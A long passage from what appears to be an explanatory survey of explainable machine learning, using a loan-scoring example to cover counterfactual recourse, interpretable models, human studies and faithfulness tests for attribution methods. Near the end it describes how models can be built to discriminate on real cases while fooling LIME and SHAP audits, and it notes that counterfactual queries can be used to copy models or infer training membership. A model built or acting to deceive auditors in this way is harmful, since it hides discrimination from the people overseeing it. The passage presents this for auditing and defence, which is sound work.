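Here x is the original case, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the target output (50 for the loan) and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving far from the original case. The search raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to the target. For a neural network, the software that trained the model can run the search by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the input instead.

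Their preferred distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person in the data is from the median for feature k. Suppose it is 10 for both income and debt, and leave the missed payment alone for now. Raising income to 60 is then a distance of 3, and cutting debt to 26.25 is a distance of 1.875, so the debt route is nearer. With λ at 0.01, the search stops at a debt of about 34 percent and a score of 43.75, because getting closer to 50 would add more distance than it saves in penalty. With λ at 1, the score is 49.94.

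This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answer easier to explain. If the formula squared each difference instead, the nearest approved case would have an income of 38.4 and a debt of 31.5 percent.

If more than half of past borrowers never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so someone has to choose a scale by hand. If one missed payment counts as a distance of 1, the nearest approval of all is an income of 32 and no missed payment, at a distance of 1.2. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but this result would be very useful if the one on file were a mistake.

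An answer that nobody can act on can also reveal a problem with the model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for the smallest changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. Their first attempt gave meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, so they restricted race to 0 or 1 and changed the distance measure. For the two black students in their table, the smallest changes then included changing their race to white, while none of the changes for the white students involved race.

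### Answers that a person can use

Different starting points can lead the search to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest showing several. DiCE, the method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, looks for k answers at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

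The first two terms again cover the target and the distance, except that the loss is zero for any answer safely past the threshold. The determinant is larger when the answers are more varied. For two answers a distance D apart, it is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if D is 1. Users can restrict a feature's range or rule out changing it. DiCE handles the number of changed features separately, by adjusting the answers after generating them.

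Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, start from what the person can do. They define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that are within one's power to alter. Their method finds the action a that minimises

cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions feasible for a person with features x, which excludes getting younger or holding a fractional number of credit cards. Each action has a score, which can reflect how hard its changes are. For linear models, a standard solver can search a grid of allowed changes and either find the lowest-scoring action that would alter the output or prove that none exists. An ordinary search can't prove this, because it may have missed one.

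The lender's formula becomes linear once the number of missed payments is fixed at one. Suppose the applicant could raise income to no more than 40 and cut debt to no less than 35 percent. The highest possible score would then be 48, so no change within these limits would lead to approval, and honesty requires telling the applicant that.

Even a feasible change can be bad advice. Cheon and colleagues found that a model would approve one applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581. This explanation is accurate, and the model's developers ought to see it, but no lender should send it to a customer.

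There may also be many equally good answers. If the MAD for income were 16 instead of 10, the income and debt routes would be equally far away, and so would every mixture of the two. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that explanations of this type give decision makers unchecked power. A lender could, for example, mention only the route that suits its business. Showing several answers reduces this problem, and asking applicants what they can change would reduce it further.

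### When one change brings about another

All the routes so far assume that the features change independently, but the lender records debt as a percentage of income. An applicant who earns 30 and has debt equal to 45 percent of income owes 13.5. If income rises while the amount owed stays the same, the percentage falls, and the score reaches 50 at an income of about 40.9. The advised raise, to 60, is almost three times as large as the applicant needs.

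Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that explanations should account for how changing one input changes others. In their example, a bank adds a customer's salary to five times their savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 would need a salary of $100,000 if their savings stayed fixed. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 in savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest intervention, meaning an action together with everything it causes, instead of the nearest altered case.

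This requires a model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use one, because accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also argued that errors in a file can reasonably be treated as independent of one another. This argument holds for an applicant checking a record for mistakes, but it doesn't help someone planning what to do next. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes a probabilistic method as a compromise for cases where the exact causal equations are unknown.

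### Advice that expires

Suppose the applicant spends a year cutting debt to 26.25 percent, and in the meantime the lender retrains its model and the constant in the formula drops from 60 to 58. The new score is 48, and the lender refuses again. Models can disagree like this even without retraining, because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and a counterfactual that works for one can fail for another. *ElliCE* (2026) starts from this problem and looks for advice that holds across a whole set of such models.

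Safer advice usually asks people to change more. To reach 55 instead of 50, the applicant would have to cut debt to 20 percent. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods and found that none was best overall. It tested seven methods designed to give durable advice on a neural network trained on German credit records, then checked the advice against a model trained on a second, related set of records. Between 34 and 100 percent of the advice still worked, depending on the method. LARR, the method that reached 100 percent, produced no valid answers for a different neural network, which predicted reoffending. On the same reoffending data, ROAR, another durable method, changed all seven features on average, while the method of Wachter and colleagues changed only one. Each test used at most 50 people, so small differences between methods mean little.

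Advice can also stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose hiring model scores programmers higher if they are very active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity is then no longer a sign of skill, and the next version of the model may give it no weight.

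König and colleagues simulated this with several invented datasets and one real one, in which the model predicted students' first-year college grades. After the model was retrained on data that included people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80 percent, both for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal recourse that aimed only to change the prediction. It did not fall when the advice was limited to changes that make a person better qualified. The simulation made superficial changes easier than real improvement, so the ordinary methods always chose them, and the drop may be smaller elsewhere. They recommend giving only advice that improves a person's actual qualifications. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant even if the model changed.

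### What the answers give away

Counterfactuals appeal to companies partly because they don't require publishing the model. But each one reveals a point close to the line between refusal and approval. The squared-distance answer from earlier raised income by 8.4, to 38.4, and lowered debt by 13.5 percentage points, to 31.5 percent. These changes are in the same ratio as the formula's weights for someone with one missed payment, 0.5 to 0.8. A competitor who knew the distance measure could work out from this one answer which applicants with one missed payment the lender would approve.

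More complicated models take more queries to copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, reports that one attacker who knew only the distribution of each feature's values needed 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a model of people's incomes about 93 percent of the time. Giving several varied answers to each query helps applicants, but it also makes the model easier to copy. A lender that gives one answer per genuine application faces much less risk than one that runs a free online calculator.

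Counterfactuals can also help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that showing counterfactuals can substantially weaken this protection, although training with differential privacy did not necessarily make the explanations worse.

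### Past cases as explanations

An explainer can also show the loan officer real cases. The simplest method calculates the distance from the applicant to every past borrower and displays the closest few with their outcomes. However, the model may treat two similar borrowers quite differently. With a neural network, developers can instead compare the values each case produces in one of the network's inner layers, so cases count as close when the network processes them similarly.

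Some counterfactual methods also search past cases for the nearest borrower whom the model approves, such as someone with an income of 36, a debt of 30 percent and one missed payment, who scores exactly 50. Because that borrower exists, the combination of values is at least possible. Ahmed and colleagues point out that these methods depend on how many suitable cases the data contain. Privacy also limits their use, since a bank can show such files to its own staff but not to other customers.

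Prototypes are typical cases that summarise a dataset. Mothilal and colleagues mention MMD-critic, which builds a small set of prototypes one record at a time, each time adding the record that brings the set's distribution closest to that of the full data. It then picks "criticisms", which are records from the regions that the prototypes represent worst. An officer could use the prototypes to learn what an ordinary borrower looks like and the criticisms to learn which kinds of borrower are unusual.

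Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without one example, z:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the slope of the model's error on z with respect to each of the model's internal numbers, and shows which way z moved them during training. H measures how sharply the average error over all n examples curves, and so how tightly the full dataset constrains those numbers. ∇f(x) converts the resulting shift in the numbers into a change in the output.

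Suppose a crude model predicts that every borrower will repay 60 percent of their loan, the average for ten past borrowers. One of the ten repaid only 30 percent. With half the squared difference as the error, the slope for that borrower is 30 and H is 1, so the formula estimates that removing the borrower would raise the prediction by 30/10 = 3 points. The average of the other nine is actually 63.3, a rise of 3.3 points, so the formula comes close without retraining the model.

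H would need a row and a column for each of the billions of numbers in a language model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes ways to avoid computing H in full. Some methods approximate H or compress the slopes, others follow the model through its training, and others retrain it on random subsets of the data. Researchers test these methods by checking whether the scores predict the outputs of retrained models or rank documents known to support a fact above the rest.

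High scores can still mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on language models' training data did not check whether the top-scoring examples had the property in question. An example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. A safer, more modest use for the lender is to have an officer who doubts the model's score look up the past records that most influenced it and check them for errors.

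## Can the predicting model itself be made readable?

The lender could give the loan officer the formula itself, which is short enough to work through by hand, and would then need no explainer. Researchers have designed several kinds of model that stay this readable even when they are trained on thousands of records.

### Points and rules

The simplest readable model is a points score, a linear model with a few terms and small whole numbers as weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-term score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release from custody. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other terms add points for prior arrests. Someone with no prior arrests scores −1 if released at 45, a risk of 11.9 percent, and 1 if released at 22, a risk of 50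 percent.

A rule list is a series of conditions, and the first one that fits decides the case. For the loan it might read:

> If the applicant has missed a payment and debt is above 40 percent, refuse.
> Otherwise, if income is below 20, refuse.
> Otherwise, approve.

The refused applicant meets the first condition, which fully explains the refusal. The list is cruder than the formula, though. An applicant with the same debt and missed payment but an income of 60 would get the loan under the formula but not under the list.

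To learn a list from data, an algorithm can look for the one that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods pick conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they can end up with 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the CORELS algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without examining them. It found the best list for arrest records from Broward County, Florida, in less than a minute. The list's three rules use only age, sex and the number of past offences. The list predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole and that needs more than 130 facts about each person.

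Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable too if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires than against complex machine learning.

### Curves that add up

A generalized additive model learns a curve for each feature, reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up. This is more flexible than a points score, but it misses any effect that two features have only in combination. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added a small number of terms for pairs:

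g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ is the curve for one feature. fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features, which software can draw as a heat map. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where effects can be added. For a probability, that scale is usually the log odds, where 0 means 50 percent and −2.2 means about 10 percent.

The lender's formula already has this form. Its output is a score, so g does nothing. β₀ is 60, and the three curves are the straight lines 0.5(income − 40), −0.4(debt − 30) and −8·missed. The one pair, debt and missed payments, fits in a small table:

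| Debt (% of income) | No missed payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| 15 | 0 | +6 | +12 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −6 | −12 |
| 60 | 0 | −12 | −24 |

For the refused applicant, the officer reads −5, −6 and −8 off the lines and −6 off the table, which brings the score from 60 down to 35. SHAP interaction values gave the same four numbers earlier, but here the model itself adds them to compute the score. The table's top row also shows the flaw that an officer could have missed for years. A missed payment adds 10 points there and subtracts only 8 on its line, so it raises the score overall.

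Even so, the same model can be drawn in more than one way. If the lender added the values from the missed-payments line to the table and removed the line, the refused applicant's entry would be −14 instead of −6, but every score would stay the same. Anyone reading a single graph needs to know what the other graphs include.

The explainable boosting machine, the best-known modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees. If each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for income, however many, add up to a single curve.

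The curves can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that they are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know, and proposes a model in which each pair's surface is a single smooth hill or valley. On bicycle-hire data, Koike's model with 15 such surfaces had a typical error of 66. This was much lower than the 100 for an explainable boosting machine without pairs, but a third higher than the 49 for one with pairs, which is harder to read.

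### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The project's aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

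Another team member's method learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the new model was supposed to help decide whom to admit. If it counted asthma as a sign of low risk, it could lead hospitals to send home patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

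The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected this, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received faster care, and a network had learned to predict lower risk for them. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

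Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on records of 14,199 patients from that project. It had 46 curves and 10 pairs, which the software selected from 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so, suspiciously, did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a graph. An odd shape in the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

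This model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two black-box methods based on many trees, so readability did not reduce performance here, at least compared with those two. But the graphs showed only that asthma lowered the predicted risk. People needed medical knowledge to see that this was dangerous, and they could easily have missed a similar effect in an unfamiliar lab test.

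The approach is also harder to use on bigger problems. The model that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to one patient's risk and reading the top of the list. This gives an exact account of that patient's prediction, but 4,000 graphs are too many for anyone to read in search of another rule like the asthma one.

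### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks nobody should use a black box with an explainer attached for decisions such as bail or medical treatment if a readable model would do.

One argument for making the model itself readable is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, a tenth of the people affected get a false account, and nobody knows which people they are. Even an explanation that matched every output could misstate how the model works. For example, it could reproduce the predictions from race when the model used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

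This is a strong objection to simplified copies of a model, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. The statement that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 60 is exactly true of the lender's model, and it isn't meant to describe the rest of the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that they don't help a person combine the score with facts outside the database. A judge who can see that a score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge knows to consider it separately, but a judge using a black box may count it twice or not at all.

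Readable models are often as accurate as complex ones. Gunning and Aha describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability and illustrate it with a graph of methods, but Rudin objects that the graph plots no data. Rudin reports that when features already mean something, such as age or debt, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well once an analyst has prepared the data properly. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again.

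Rudin accepts that readable models take more skill and computing time to build, and that companies find it hard to charge for a model that fits on an index card. One proposal would ban black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder one would require companies that sell a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

### What readability costs on tables of data

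The evidence on accuracy depends heavily on which readable model is compared. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Linear models reached 919 at best, while LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, reached 1,532, a gap that means LightGBM should win about 97 of every 100 comparisons. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error about 31 percent lower than the linear model's, but only 8 percent lower than LightGBM's. Competing methods have become stronger since. In the full ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the leader, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95 percent of its comparisons.

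But a linear model is the simplest kind of readable model, and averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, XGBoost, another method that adds up trees, scored 0.716 and logistic regression scored 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358. A decision tree, which is also readable if it is small, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so logistic regression did badly there because it is linear. XGBoost still had the best score on six of the seven datasets.

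Additive models that include pairs of features should outperform linear ones, and most of the evidence suggests that they do. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on many features acting together. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also finds explainable boosting machines competitive with XGBoost, although its figures come from the documentation of the software that implements these machines. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 216 datasets, but it tests 16 readable methods only against one another. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting numbers, though no method consistently led at sorting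 cases into classes.

Rudin is right that readable models don't have to be less accurate, but they aren't always as good as unreadable ones. A lender can find out only by training both kinds on its own records, so the milder of Rudin's proposals is easier to defend. Rudin would add that comparing models on a fixed dataset leaves out the main benefit of readable ones, which is that people can read the model, fix the data and train again. That is a fair criticism of benchmarks, but it is hard to say how often the gain would be as large as it was in New York.

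Pretrained models may narrow the gap further. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that produces the curves of an additive model for a new dataset in one pass. People can read the curves, which make the predictions, even though they cannot read the network that produced them.

### Images and text

Additive models are of little use for photographs because people can't interpret a curve for the brightness of a single pixel. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by predicting in two steps. A neural network scores concepts that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its beak, and a simple model then predicts the species from those scores alone. A user who sees that the network got the wing colour wrong can correct it and see how the answer changes. The 2020 paper "Concept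 Bottleneck Models" introduced the design and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

Someone has to label the training pictures with all these concepts, which is expensive. Only the second step, from concept scores to prediction, is readable. A doctor can see that a high score for bone spurs raised the predicted severity of arthritis, but not what in the X-ray produced that score. The scores can also include information beyond the concepts they are named after, because training favours any score that improves the final answer. Rudin's claim that some kinds of readability need not reduce accuracy, even in computer vision, is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence does not show that this is true of every kind.

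Language models are harder still to make readable. A layer of named concepts can work for sorting reviews into positive and negative, but no list of concepts covers everything people write about. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI instead trained small language models with most of their internal connections fixed at zero. They could then trace how a model did simple jobs, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. Cutting more connections made the models easier to follow but less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones readable.

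### Do people use a readable model better?

All this assumes that people make better use of a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the flats, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

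The two-feature model was easy to learn. It priced a flat at $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. People who saw those weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even those who saw none. But on ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. All the groups would have done better by copying the model.

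The researchers included flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms to see whether people could catch a mistake. One invented flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula's price of about $1.5 million was far too high.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a clear model |
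| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse with a clear model, but no difference with the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept people busy with the weights from noticing the bathrooms. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since both a prior estimate and a warning direct attention to the flat itself. The participants were lay people, and the test relied on a few strange flats and one kind of model, so a professional valuer might behave differently. The researchers had read the model's weights, seen that it overvalued bathrooms, and chosen flats where it would fail. Readability helped people looking for faults in the model, much as it helped the doctors in the pneumonia project, but hindered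 those pricing one flat after another.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were employees whose job is to decide how many of each product to send to each shop. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an account from MIT's business school, half of the decisions came with a recommendation from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that the employees could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

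Employees accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often, and their results were better when they used it. When they overruled the simple model, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less, even where the two models performed about equally well. In interviews, employees told stories about why the simple model had produced a strange number and why they knew better. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

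The two models differed in more than readability, however. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque one, and the interviews suggest that they trusted it partly for this reason. The experiment can't separate the effect of readability from that of the colleagues' involvement. A company could test this at very little cost by having the same colleagues vouch for a readable model.

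## How can we tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

If people can read a model directly, the model itself explains its outputs. If a lender instead uses a black-box model with a separate explainer, somebody has to check that the explanation matches what the model did.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful, meaning true of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly like the tracings. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, but an edge detector can produce a similar outline without using the network at all.

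Comparing explanations with experts' opinions also tests plausibility. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) mentions a study of chest X-rays in which seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. That is a problem for a doctor who wants help finding disease, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. If a network relied on a watermark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark and so disagree with the radiologists.

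Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing something, such as the input, and checking whether the explanation predicted the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the explanation's scores to predict the effects of a stated kind of change to within a stated margin. It also requires the model's training to have covered changes of that kind, because otherwise a large change in the output may only mean that the altered input was unlike the training data.

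### Taking features away

A deletion test replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest and watches the output. For the refused applicant, resetting one feature at a time to the reference applicant's value gives:

| Feature reset | New score | Rise | Shapley share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 49 | 14 | 11 |
| Debt | 47 | 12 | 9 |
| Income | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The order is the same, but two of the sizes differ because resetting either debt or the missed payment removes their whole interaction, while the Shapley shares divide it between them.

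The full test resets the features one after another and keeps them reset. In the order of the Shapley shares, the score rises from 35 to 49, 55 and 60. An explanation that ranked income first and the missed payment last would give 35, 40, 52 and 60, which is a worse result because the score climbs more slowly. An insertion test starts with the reference applicant and substitutes the refused applicant's values, most important first, and the score falls from 60 to 52, 40 and 35.

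Shapley values would do worse than a cruder method if both were judged by how closely they match the rise from each single reset. The cruder method multiplies each slope by the applicant's difference from the reference. It gave −14, −12 and −5, which match the sizes of the rises exactly. Another common check is whether the shares add up to the whole difference. Sarpong and Commey list it among several tests that are not equivalent. Shapley values pass it automatically, but so would an explanation that attributed all 25 points to income.

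The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. Suppose a model returns 3a + b, where a is 1 and b is 10. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for a and by 10 for b, so methods that rank b first score better. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so methods that rank a first score better. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens with linear models in general. Replacing pixels with zeros favours integrated gradients and its relatives, while adding noise favours plain slopes.

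Picard and colleagues found the same problem in a real image network, where they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking from the deletion test changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed parts of the picture. The insertion test gave a steadier ranking, but for a bad reason. It starts from a picture with everything removed, and about 80 percent of a method's score comes from the stage when the picture still looks nothing like a photograph. Of the replacements they tried, those that removed information well also made the pictures stranger. They propose a new replacement, an artificial image designed to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which does better both at removing information and at keeping the pictures realistic.

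### Retraining without the features

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train a new model that has never seen the deleted features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, which deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. If the explanation is good, the loss should be large. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better on this test than a random ranking, and how the methods compared with each other varied between datasets.

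Krishna and colleagues object that people often need explanations of models they can't retrain. Retraining also shows only whether a feature holds information that the rest of the data lacks, so it can miss a feature that the original model relied on. Suppose the lender deletes the missed payments and retrains on files that still contain the flag for reminder letters. The new model can use the flag instead and lose no accuracy, so the test would count missed payments as unimportant, even though the original model used them and ignored the flag.

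### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations by changing the model rather than the inputs. They took a trained image network, replaced its learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

Plain slopes and Grad-CAM changed when layers of the model were given random weights, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions soon bore no relation to the original ones. The method multiplies slopes by the difference between the picture and a baseline, so the picture remains visible in the explanation whatever the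 slopes are.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. That network cannot have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, since the label "zero" had been attached to random digits. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the zero in a picture of one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. A map of an ordinary photograph of one bird may look right by accident, because the photograph contains little else to outline. The original finding is still a warning about such photographs,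 which are what most users see.

### Planting the answer

The two-object pictures are also an example of planted ground truth, where the researcher chooses what the model must use, trains it to do so, and checks whether the explanation identifies it. In one set, each picture contained a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit, so a faithful method had to highlight different parts of the same picture for the two networks.

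The most direct test is to check an explanation against what the model actually used, but this works only when somebody already knows what that was. A method that finds the one deciding object in a staged picture may still fail on a credit model that weighs hundreds of features.

Researchers can test explanations on real models by changing the models' internal values and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features inside a language model. When a linear classifier read those features, their SHAP scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of each change's effect, and almost none with the effect's direction. The classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

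### Methods that disagree

Most users can't run these tests, so they compare explanations with one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. 22 of them said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered explanations to disagree when they had different top features, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. Hardly any compared the raw numbers, which are on different scales.

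Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They applied six methods to models for tables, text and images:

| Model | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News classifier | Top 11 words, by position in the ranking | Under 10% agreement for most pairs of methods |
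| Image network | LIME and KernelSHAP, on patches | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Image network | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on pixels | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the picture. On a table of criminal records, it consistently agreed with plain slopes, as integrated gradients did with slopes multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Picard and colleagues' proof separates the methods in the same way. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, one group the effect of small changes and the other the distance from a baseline.

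Explanations from one method can also disagree when they use different baselines. If the approved person with 45 percent debt replaces the original reference applicant, income replaces debt among the top two Shapley shares, so feature agreement for the top two is one half. Stating the baseline makes this kind of disagreement harmless.

Few practitioners resolve disagreements this way. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more. That would help data scientists, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

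Some instability comes from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can still differ. Suppose one lender's model uses missed payments and another's uses the reminder flag. A faithful ranking must put missed payments first for one model and the flag first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap like this, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The program Lean has checked the proof. A lender could give up completeness and report the two features as tied.

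### Models built to fool the explainer

LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest company could exploit this. Using criminal records, crime figures for communities and German credit files, they built models that discriminated on real cases, in some experiments purely by race, but followed a harmless rule when an input looked invented. The resulting explanations made the models look unbiased.

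An auditor who sees only LIME or SHAP output therefore can't clear a company that has a reason to cheat. But the trick doesn't change the decisions on real cases, so an auditor can still catch it by comparing real outcomes. The New York regulator used this method in the Apple Card case when it analysed the applicants' data.

### Why a share doesn't give a direction

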